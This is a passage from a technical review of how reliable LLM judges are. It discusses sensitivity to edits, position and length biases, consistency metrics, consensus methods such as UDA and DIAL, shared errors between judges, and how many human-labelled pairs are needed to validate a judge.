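Llama 4 Scout scored very well on consistency, but it changed its verdict after only 9% of the edits that should have mattered. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most sensitive judge and the least likely to repeat its own grade. This inconsistency may be partly because it grades in finer steps, which gives it more chances to land on a neighbouring grade.

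The gap between the judges' average invariance (0.945) and sensitivity (0.319) is less damning than it looks, because the researchers chose cut-offs that guaranteed high invariance. In signal detection terms, sensitivity is a hit rate and 1 minus invariance is a false-alarm rate, so treating the averages as one judge's results gives a d′ of about 1.1. If the scores are roughly normal, a looser cut-off would let that judge respond correctly to about 71% of each kind of edit. These judges can therefore detect overstatement to some extent, but a cut-off strict enough to ignore nearly all irrelevant edits also makes them miss most relevant ones.

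The invariance figure of 0.945 also does not measure whether a judge favours long answers, the best-known text-feature bias. Chen and colleagues planned two kinds of lengthening edit but dropped them because the annotators could not agree well enough on whether the edits left the claim unchanged.

All seven judges were less sensitive to a claim that had become more confident (0.262 on average) than to one that had become broader (0.383). The abstract says these two kinds of overstatement respond in opposite ways when a model is told to be accurate, but according to the body of the paper, nobody has run that experiment. Nor has anyone run the planned test of whether combining several verdicts improves sensitivity.

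It is unclear how far the result extends to general preference. The study covers four domains, but its edits all concern overstated scientific claims, and most of the judges are small, cheap models. Someone choosing between two chatbot answers might not notice that one leaves out a "may", or might even prefer the more confident version. A judge that also missed the omission could still agree with that person.

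### Other tests of sensitivity

Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues measured sensitivity in judges in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (2024), two years before Chen and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had done so. The earlier study also covered a wider range of tasks. Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues introduced errors into good answers, such as wrong facts, faulty calculations and ignored instructions, and human reviewers checked the results. The study also included 516 edits that should not affect the score. On average, five widely used judges missed the drop in quality more than half the time. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) also combines edits that should change a verdict with edits that should not.

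In *MAWILE*, Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) measured judges' accuracy as well as their balance and consistency. The table shows three judges that graded MT-Bench conversations from 1 to 10.

| Judge | Accuracy | Changed when asked again | Changed after an irrelevant edit | Lowered the score after a harmful edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59.0% | 4.0% | 12.2% | 68.9% |
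| GPT-5.6 Luna | 53.6% | 3.2% | 5.7% | 65.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.6% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 53.0% |

Among these three judges, the more consistent a judge was, the less accurate it was, so someone who chose by consistency alone would pick the least accurate one.

That order did not hold everywhere. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Gemma was the least accurate judge and also the most affected by irrelevant edits. Accuracy can also be misleading. Gemma judged 91% of the solutions correctly but caught only 9% of the errors that Hassell and colleagues introduced into solutions it had accepted. This could happen if most of the original solutions were correct and Gemma accepted nearly everything.

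Models wrote and checked the edits in this study, so some "harmful" edits may have done little harm. Having a different model write the edits changed the detection rates by 7.5 percentage points on average, but changed the rates for irrelevant edits by only 0.5 points.

### Random errors and constant leans

A judge can also give different verdicts on the same pair for no apparent reason. *The Coin Flip Judge?* put each of its 29 questions to two judges 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that question. The average was 23.6% for about half of the questions and 2.9% for the rest.

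Repeating a comparison and taking the majority verdict reduces this randomness. A single verdict matched the majority of all 50 verdicts about 87% of the time, and the majority of 11 matched it 95% of the time. But these figures measure agreement with the judge's own usual verdict, which could be wrong. The paper calls the 13.6% "incorrect" outcomes, although it has no human labels for these answers.

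Repeating a comparison and taking the majority verdict can make a constant lean worse. Suppose two answers are equally good and a judge chooses the one in slot A 60% of the time. If it compares them 11 times in the same order, the majority verdict will be A about 75% of the time, and with 51 comparisons this rises to about 93%. The skew on such pairs rises from 0.1 to 0.25 and then to 0.43, because voting removes the randomness that was partly hiding the lean. The same happens with a lean towards long answers.

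*The Coin Flip Judge?* does not cleanly separate the two sources of error. It shuffled the order of the answers between repeats, so some of the apparent randomness could be an order effect. It also uses "A" both for the answer shown first and for the answer GPT-4o-mini wrote, so the first-slot preference it reports for GPT-4o-mini as a judge may partly reflect a preference for GPT-4o-mini's answers. With the randomness setting at zero, that judge's verdicts varied only 2.8% of the time, which is surprisingly little if it strongly favors the first slot and the order was shuffled.

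Measures of consistency under rewording also fail to detect errors that a judge repeats. Bellibatlu and colleagues score a judge by how often it gives the same verdict under two wordings of an instruction, and they note that a judge that was always wrong in the same way would score a perfect 1.0. Norman and colleagues' judges are a milder case, since their verdicts are highly repeatable but skewed.

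Some reliability statistics don't describe the judge. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, examined KR-20, which psychologists use to check whether the items on a test rank people consistently. When Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 short science answers against ten-point checklists, its verdicts had a KR-20 of 0.5223. A fully correct set of verdicts on the same answers had a KR-20 of 0.5231.

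The two values are so close because KR-20 depends heavily on how much the answers differ in quality. In Zhu's simulations, a judge with the same error rate could get anything from 0.01 to 0.68, depending on the set of answers. KR-20 also did not show that the judge was too lenient. Correct labels were needed to find that it accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present.

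### How much of a benchmark can surface features predict?

Human labels would expose the judge that always chooses the longer answer only if people often prefer the shorter one. Chen and colleagues tested how well surface features alone could predict the labels in popular benchmarks. They trained three simple predictors on the answers' text and tested them on held-out examples. One used only length, one used ten features such as punctuation, digits and hedging words, and one used strings of three to five characters.

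Given both answers, such a predictor matched 67.4% of the human votes on MT-Bench, where guessing would match 50%. It matched 62.4% of the labels on both RewardBench and its successor, RewardBench 2, and 54.7% on RM-Bench, whose designers deliberately varied the style of the better and worse answers. The abstract refers to five benchmarks, but the fifth, HelpSteer2, has answers rated one at a time and has no result for pairs.

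A program that cannot assess whether an answer is right can therefore get more than half of the way from guessing to the 81% agreement between two people on MT-Bench, excluding ties. Norman and colleagues' 21 judges agreed with people 79% to 85% of the time, so they were probably doing more than such a program does, but much less of their agreement is evidence of good judgment than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

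The longer answers may be better, so this doesn't show that people vote for surface features. A predictor could also learn to recognize the style of the stronger of MT-Bench's six models, which win more often because their answers are better. The third predictor uses strings of characters, which can include whole words, so it has some access to content. Chen and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the MT-Bench votes mostly reflect a preference for length.

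Length alone may account for much of the result, though. Bellibatlu and colleagues report that people chose the longer answer in about 70% of the usable MT-Bench comparisons. RewardBench's designers tried to prevent judges from succeeding by choosing long answers, but the shorter answer is now correct on 59.7% of pairs, so a judge that always chose it would beat guessing by nearly ten points.

### What this does to the link between bias and agreement

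The same bias can look harmless on one benchmark and serious on another. Suppose a judge is right on 80% of pairs when it considers the content, but on a random fifth of pairs it decides by length alone. If the longer answer wins on 70% of MT-Bench pairs and 40.3% of RewardBench pairs, its expected agreement is:

| Judge | MT-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| No length bias | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Chooses the longer answer on a fifth of pairs | 78.0% | 72.1% |
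| Chooses the shorter answer on a fifth of pairs | 70.0% | 75.9% |

The lean towards long answers lowers agreement by 2 points on MT-Bench and 8 on RewardBench. For a weaker judge that is right only 60% of the time, the same lean would raise agreement on MT-Bench by 2 points. Across judges, length bias could therefore correlate positively or negatively with agreement, depending on how the benchmark's designers chose their pairs.

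This problem doesn't affect slot skew, because the order is random. But surface cues still affect how to interpret a rise in agreement. A judge that answers A on 40% of pairs regardless of the texts, and chooses the longer answer on the rest, has a decision rate of 0.7 and would agree with people about 62% of the time on MT-Bench. Without its slot lean, it would always choose the longer answer, which would bring its decision rate to 0.5 and its agreement to 70%.

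This judge considers only length, yet it would show the same relationship between balance and agreement that Zhou and colleagues found. Their result could therefore be real without showing that balanced prompts make a judge better at recognizing quality. This is plausible because longer summaries also tended to get higher human scores on SummEval, one of their three benchmarks. Nobody seems to have checked how much of the gain from ZEPO a surface predictor could explain.

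### When people disagree with each other

Uncertain human labels can also hide a judge's mistakes. Suppose two people each choose the better answer in 100 pairs, and they agree on 60. A judge matches them on 45 of those 60. On the other 40, it matches exactly one of them, because they chose different answers. On average, the judge agrees with each person on 45 + 20 = 65 pairs. This 65% agreement is higher than the 60% between the two people, so the judge looks better than a person even though it is wrong on a quarter of the pairs where both people gave the same answer.

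In *Beyond correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) grouped items by how much the human labels varied and found this pattern in several datasets. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha for Claude 3 Sonnet on MNLI, where five people decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

| Human labels | Share of items | People with each other | Judge with human majority |
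|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Less agreement | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The judge gave a different answer on 11% of the items where all five people agreed, even though it appears to be as good as a person overall. Elangovan and colleagues conclude that the overall similarity is largely an artifact of uncertain labels, and recommend reporting agreement separately for certain and uncertain items.

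However, the comparison is somewhat unfair to the judge. The five people agree perfectly in the second row only because the researchers selected items on which they agreed. A sixth person would sometimes disagree with them too. A fairer test would compare both the judge and one of the five people with the other four.

MT-Bench has far fewer pairs with enough votes for this analysis. Elangovan and colleagues report results for 126 pairs from three match-ups between models, each with at least three votes. GPT-4 as judge agreed with the human majority on 88 of them (70%). It agreed with the voters on 40 (78%) of the 51 pairs where they were unanimous. These samples are small and the judge is old, but its 11 disagreements with unanimous voters are much better evidence of error than its disagreements on contested pairs.

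Swapping the order of two answers mostly changes a judge's verdict when the answers are close in quality, and people probably disagree most on the same pairs. If voters split 55 to 45 on a pair, switching the judge's choice from the less popular answer to the more popular one raises its expected agreement with a single voter by only 10 percentage points, compared with 80 points if they split 90 to 10. A benchmark with one vote per pair could therefore show almost no gain from removing an order effect, even if the judge now sided with the majority more often.

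## Can balance stand in for human labels?

A developer without human labels can use balance to reject a bad prompt, but usually not to choose between two decent ones. A 79/21 split caps agreement at 71%, so a prompt that produces one is clearly worth rewording. The constant-push model predicts that agreement differs by less than 0.1 percentage points between a 53/47 prompt and a 51/49 prompt, and almost any difference in discrimination would outweigh that.

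Other methods also need few or no labels, but each relies on an assumption:

| Method | Human labels needed | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced choices | None | The candidates discriminate about equally well |
| Consistent verdicts | None | Better judges contradict themselves less |
| Consensus of several judges | None | The judges' mistakes differ and cancel out |
| Consensus fitted to human votes | Tens to hundreds | The judges' shared preference resembles people's |
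| Prompt search using human ratings | Tens to hundreds | Future texts resemble the rated ones |

### Scoring judges by consistency

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* introduces SAGE, a test of how much a judge contradicts itself. SAGE has 650 questions with six answers each. The judge compares every pair of answers in both orders, which gives 30 verdicts per question. It then receives two scores. The first is the flip rate, except that a win in one order and a tie in the other also counts as a flip. The second is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for all 30 to fit one ranking. This second score is meant to catch cycles, where X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X.

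Across 13 models, the two scores had Spearman correlations of 0.80 and 0.79 with error rates on LLMBar's adversarial pairs, and 0.89 and 0.88 with error rates on RewardBench 2. With so few models, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.80 is roughly 0.4 to 0.9. Still, these correlations are similar to those between flip rate and kappa in Norman and colleagues' data, and much stronger than any for skew in those data.

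The second score adds little to the first. Every pair that flips needs at least one changed verdict, so the second score can't be lower than the number of flipped pairs. In the easier half of the test, Gemini 2.5 Pro flipped on 7.2% of the 15 pairs per question, an average of 1.08 pairs, and its second score was 1.09. For all 13 models, flips account for at least about 89% of the second score in both halves, so cycles are evidently rare once order effects are set aside.

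The paper argues that the second score is a lower bound on a judge's errors, because correct verdicts would form a consistent ranking. This is true, but the bound is loose. It implies that at least 3.6% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts are wrong, and it would be zero for a judge that always chose the longer answer. Both labelled benchmarks mostly record correctness, so these correlations do not show that SAGE predicts agreement with people's preferences.

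SAGE may be less useful for choosing between prompts, since the paper reports that changing the prompt made little difference to Qwen3-4B's scores. That stability is reassuring for someone comparing models.

The paper also uses SAGE to question human labels, since human verdicts "flipped" between the two orders of a pair on 33.2% of the harder pairs, compared with 25.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But different people judged the two orders, so the human figure includes ordinary disagreement between two people, while Gemini's figure compares the model with itself.

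Consistency also doesn't show which of two consistent judges is right when they disagree. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, the judges usually repeated their own verdicts but agreed with each other only 76% of the time.

### Pulling judges towards their consensus

One response to such disputes is to trust the judges' average. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small neural network, without human labels, to move each judge's ratings towards the average of ten judges.

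The method builds on Elo, a rating system from chess. Each judge keeps its own rating of every chatbot, and after each comparison it updates chatbot i's rating:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is normally fixed at 32. If two chatbots have equal ratings, the expected result is 0.5 and the winner gains 16 points. UDA's network sets K separately for each comparison and can replace the 1 or 0 with a value in between. If it set K to 10 and counted the win as 0.7, the winner would gain only 2 points.

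The network bases these choices on how similar the two answers are to each other and how similar each is to the answer the judge would have written. It can therefore learn to give a win less weight when the winning answer resembles the judge's own. Zhang and colleagues trained it on 500 prompts, with the same ten models serving as both chatbots and judges, then tested it on 100 new prompts with human labels.

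| Method | Spread between judges | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Elo | 193.95 | 0.651 |
| UDA | 70.97 | 0.812 |
| UDA without the judge's own answer | 65.64 | 0.510 |

The spread is the standard deviation of each chatbot's ratings across the ten judges, averaged over chatbots. UDA reduced this spread by 63.4% and raised the average correlation with human ratings by 24.7% in relative terms.

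The last row is the most informative for someone without labels. When Zhang and colleagues removed the information about the judge's own answer, the judges agreed with each other even more, but their agreement with people fell below ordinary Elo's. They call this a "false consensus". A developer who could see only the spread would have picked the worst of the three methods.

The simple average of the ten judges' ordinary ratings had a correlation of 0.89 with human ratings, higher than UDA's 0.812. Anyone who can run all ten judges would apparently do better to average their ratings and skip the network. UDA might still be useful for correcting one judge when running the other nine is too expensive.

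Averaging works only to the extent that the judges err in opposite directions. Suppose three judges' scores for a chatbot are off by −20, 0 and 50 points, an average error of 10. Moving each score halfway towards the average score changes the errors to −5, 5 and 30, and their total size falls from 70 to 40. If the errors are instead 10, 30 and 50, the same step gives 20, 30 and 40, and the total stays at 90. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method could reinforce a bias that most judges share, such as a preference for long answers.

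Giving the judges different weights does not avoid this problem. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) estimates each judge's reliability and each model's quality together from the verdicts alone, and reports better agreement with human preferences than equal weighting. But without labels, a judge's reliability can only be measured by how well it agrees with the ranking the judges share. If most of them overvalued length, a judge that didn't would probably get less weight.

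### How often do judges share their mistakes?

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested whether a different kind of judge makes different mistakes. They compared three LLM judges with two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no explanation. All five rated texts against the same written criteria, on nine sets of items with human labels.

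On all seven sets with graded criteria, the judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels. On ratings of chatbot answers from HelpSteer2, for example, the average weighted kappa was 0.66 between judges and 0.31 between judges and labels. The judges in these comparisons included Jev, one of the decision models.

Rao and Callison-Burch then took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven sets. The three LLM judges gave 252 verdicts on those items, and 96.0% repeated Jev's wrong answer. If the errors had been independent, about 50.3% would have repeated it, based on how often each LLM gave that same wrong answer on similar items. For the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

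Some of these "errors" may be debatable. Among items rated by several people, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items the raters disagreed about. But the judges also clearly differed from people in the same direction, and a consensus among the judges would preserve that difference. On a set of learners' essays, 36.3% of people's ratings were in the top two levels, compared with at most 4.2% for Jev and each of the three LLM judges. A judge that graded more like people would therefore have looked like the outlier.

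Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much independent evidence a panel provides. Nine judges from seven model families labelled 1,000 items from MNLI, the sentence-pair task described earlier, and the majority of 100 human annotators set the correct answer. The number of effective votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a φ of 0.391, that is 9 / 4.128, or 2.18 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 2.6. When all nine judges gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of this quality would almost never be unanimously wrong.

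The best single judge was about as accurate as the panel on MNLI and more accurate on two related tasks, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. But finding the best judge requires human labels. Without them, using a panel at least avoids the risk of picking the worst judge.

The judges in the UDA experiment could share errors and still reach the 0.89 correlation. The correlation is calculated from ratings of ten chatbots averaged over many answers, so judges can make the same mistakes on individual answers and still rank the chatbots well.

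### DIAL: fitting a consensus to human votes

Cai and colleagues separate order effects from differences between models and people, which balance and consensus leave mixed together. They ran 21 judges on Chatbot Arena, MT-Bench and PandaLM, always in both orders, and collected over 410,000 judgments. Their method, DIAL, first estimates each judge's order effect and the preferences that the judges share. It then fits the shared preferences to a limited number of human votes.

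The first stage uses the log-odds model described earlier, with plus b when chatbot i's answer comes first:

logit(p) = s_i − s_j ± b

Suppose a judge chooses chatbot i's answers 90% of the time when they come first and 40% of the time when they come second. The log-odds are 2.20 and −0.41. Their average, 0.90, is the judge's estimate of the quality difference, and half the gap between them, 1.30, is the order effect. Without the order effect, the judge would choose i 71% of the time. Averaging 90% and 40% gives 65%, which still favors i but understates the preference.

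The order effect can often be estimated even if no pair appears in both orders. Suppose X comes first against Y, Y comes first against Z, and Z comes first against X. Adding the three log-odds cancels all the quality scores:

(s_X − s_Y + b) + (s_Y − s_Z + b) + (s_Z − s_X + b) = 3b

However, if every chatbot is compared with only one baseline, and the baseline always comes first, there is no such loop. A strong baseline would then produce the same results as a strong preference for the first slot.

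The second stage assumes that people's scores are a multiple of the judges' shared scores, so human votes are needed only to estimate that multiple. With 20 chatbots, using votes alone means estimating 19 numbers. For n votes, the expected loss from estimation error is about 19/(2n) with votes alone and 1/(2n) with the shared scores. At 100 votes, these losses are 0.095 and 0.005. The shared scores also add a fixed loss if they don't match people's preferences. If that loss is 0.01, using the shared scores is better up to about 900 votes.

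This basic version can't learn a new ranking from people. Multiplying all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change the chatbots' order, so the ranking is still the judges' consensus. Cai and colleagues therefore also offer an adaptive version, in which human votes can change the shared scores. It sets the judges' weight by estimating how well each weighting would predict human votes left out of the fit.

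Cai and colleagues tested unbalanced ordering on the five judges whose verdicts changed most when the answers were swapped. They kept every comparison in one order but only 5% of the swapped copies. A method that pooled the verdicts and ignored order became much worse at predicting held-out human votes. DIAL stayed stable on all three benchmarks, even when they added eight artificial judges that chose the first slot 90% of the time regardless of the answers.

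With all 21 judges, both versions of DIAL also produced rankings close to people's on Chatbot Arena from small numbers of votes. Votes alone did not reliably give a usable fit until there were 800, because a chatbot that has won or lost every comparison gets an infinite score. With 800 votes or more, adding LLM scores to the votes helped only slightly. A competing method that also combined the two raised Kendall's τ by 0.017 to 0.056 over votes alone, and the adaptive version of DIAL was generally within 0.013 of that method. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For 20 chatbots, which form 190 pairs, a gain of 0.056 means about five more pairs in the right order.

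The results for few human labels were broadly similar on MT-Bench and PandaLM, but those benchmarks have very few chatbots to rank. When LLM judgments were scarce, the basic version got worse on all three benchmarks, while the adaptive version relied more on the human votes. All these results exclude ties, which made up 30% of the human labels on Chatbot Arena, counting "both bad" votes.

Cai and colleagues stress that removing order effects does not by itself align a judge with people, because the judge's own preferences remain. In a simulation where people's preferences differed from those the judges shared, the basic version stopped improving no matter how many votes it received.

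In the real data, human votes also showed that shared scores estimated from all Chatbot Arena questions did not fit the non-English ones. A statistical test rejected those scores in every usable split of the data, while shared scores estimated from the non-English questions alone passed every time. Some chatbots were probably relatively better or worse in other languages, and perfectly balanced verdicts would not have revealed the mismatch.

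### Searching for prompts with human ratings

A prompt search can also use human ratings directly, instead of seeking balance as ZEPO does. One label-free alternative, *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025), uses an LLM judge to compare the outputs of competing prompts, but it requires a judge that someone already trusts.

In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) studied judges that rate shop chatbots for bias, toxicity and personalization on a scale from 1 to 5. Each judge rated 500 conversation turns, and several methods revised its prompt at up to six points using human ratings of the turns so far. After turn 214, the researchers abruptly changed the mix of high-rated and low-rated turns.

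The table shows how much some of the methods reduced the judge's average error compared with the original prompt, in runs that began with low-rated turns:

| Judge and method | Before the change | Just after | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano, new rubric | 58.0% | −12.1% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, new rules and examples, then new rubric | 57.9% | 6.8% | 34.0% |
| Gemma 4, new rubric | 59.2% | −11.0% | 38.6% |
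| Gemma 4, new rules and examples | 58.7% | 31.3% | 51.0% |
| Gemma 4, new examples only | 39.7% | 39.5% | 32.1% |

The gains before the change came from at most 163 rated turns. For both judges, the method with the largest gain before the change did worse than the original prompt just after it. Kleinkop and colleagues think the revised rubrics may have become too specialized to the earlier turns, but they did not test this. The largest gains at the end, 34.0% for GPT-5.4-nano and 51.0% for Gemma 4, are the best of six methods for each judge. They come from one benchmark with three runs per condition, and every turn received an immediate human rating, which few real systems would have.

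These gains can't be compared with ZEPO's because the judges scored one text at a time and the measure was error, not rank correlation. But the experiment includes a problem that label-free monitoring can't solve, because when a judge's average score rises, only human ratings can show whether the chatbot improved or the judge became too lenient.

Even a few human labels can show a judge where people draw the line between grades. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) used human labels to improve automatic judgments of whether documents are relevant to a search topic. Sixteen labels per topic raised Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, by 0.096 to 0.166. More than half of the gain came from the first four labels, one for each grade.

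### What can 100 labelled pairs show?

Suppose a judge agrees with people on 75 of 100 randomly chosen pairs, with ties excluded. The standard error is

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 100) = 0.043

so the 95% margin of error is about 8.5 percentage points, and the judge's true agreement is probably between 66% and 84%. A skew of 0.02, measured on any number of unlabelled pairs, would allow any agreement from 2% to 98%.

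| Labelled pairs | Margin of error at 75% agreement |
|---|---|
| 25 | ±17 points |
| 100 | ±8.5 points |
| 400 | ±4.2 points |
| 1,600 | ±2.1 points |

One hundred pairs are enough to show that this judge does better than chance, and to catch a judge that is consistent but badly wrong. They also give a rough estimate of how often people choose the longer text, which is the target needed to correct a length bias. Xu and colleagues used even fewer pairs, with trusted labels, to decide whether to keep such a correction.

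A sample of 100 pairs is usually too small to choose between two good judges. If they give different verdicts on 20 of the 100 pairs, the margin of error on the difference between their rates of agreement with human raters is about 9 points. In Wedgwood and colleagues' study, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 2.5 points apart. It would take about 1,200 pairs to shrink the margin of error to the size of that gap, and about twice as many to detect the gap reliably.

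Testing many prompts on the same 100 pairs creates another problem, because the winner will be partly lucky. If 25 prompts were equally good and their sampling errors were independent, the best one would look about 8.5 points better than it is. The real overestimate would be smaller, because the prompts would give the same verdicts on many pairs. Balance helps here because a developer can discard the most skewed prompts without using any labels, then compare the few that remain.

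The labelled pairs should be a random sample of the texts the judge will rate, with each pair from a different question. If 30% of human votes are ties, as on Chatbot Arena, getting 100 clear preferences takes about 143 pairs. When several people label each pair, the sample also shows how much they agree. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people's ratings correlated with each other at 0.967 on average, so noisy labels could explain little of a judge's disagreement with them.

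Choosing pairs carefully can reduce the number of human labels needed. *Metric Match* (2026) uses synthetic labels to select a representative subset for people to label, and reports needing 32.5% fewer human labels on average to estimate a judge's reliability with the same accuracy. LLM verdicts can also supplement human labels, but Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that no debiasing method can cut the number of labels needed by more than half when the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates.

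Human labels are expensive mainly when people have to repeat every judgment the LLM makes. The SAGE paper estimates that one run of 19,500 judgments would cost about $82,000 and take about 100 days with human experts, but costs less than $7 with a cheap LLM. At the same human rates, 100 judgments would cost about $420 and take about 12 hours.
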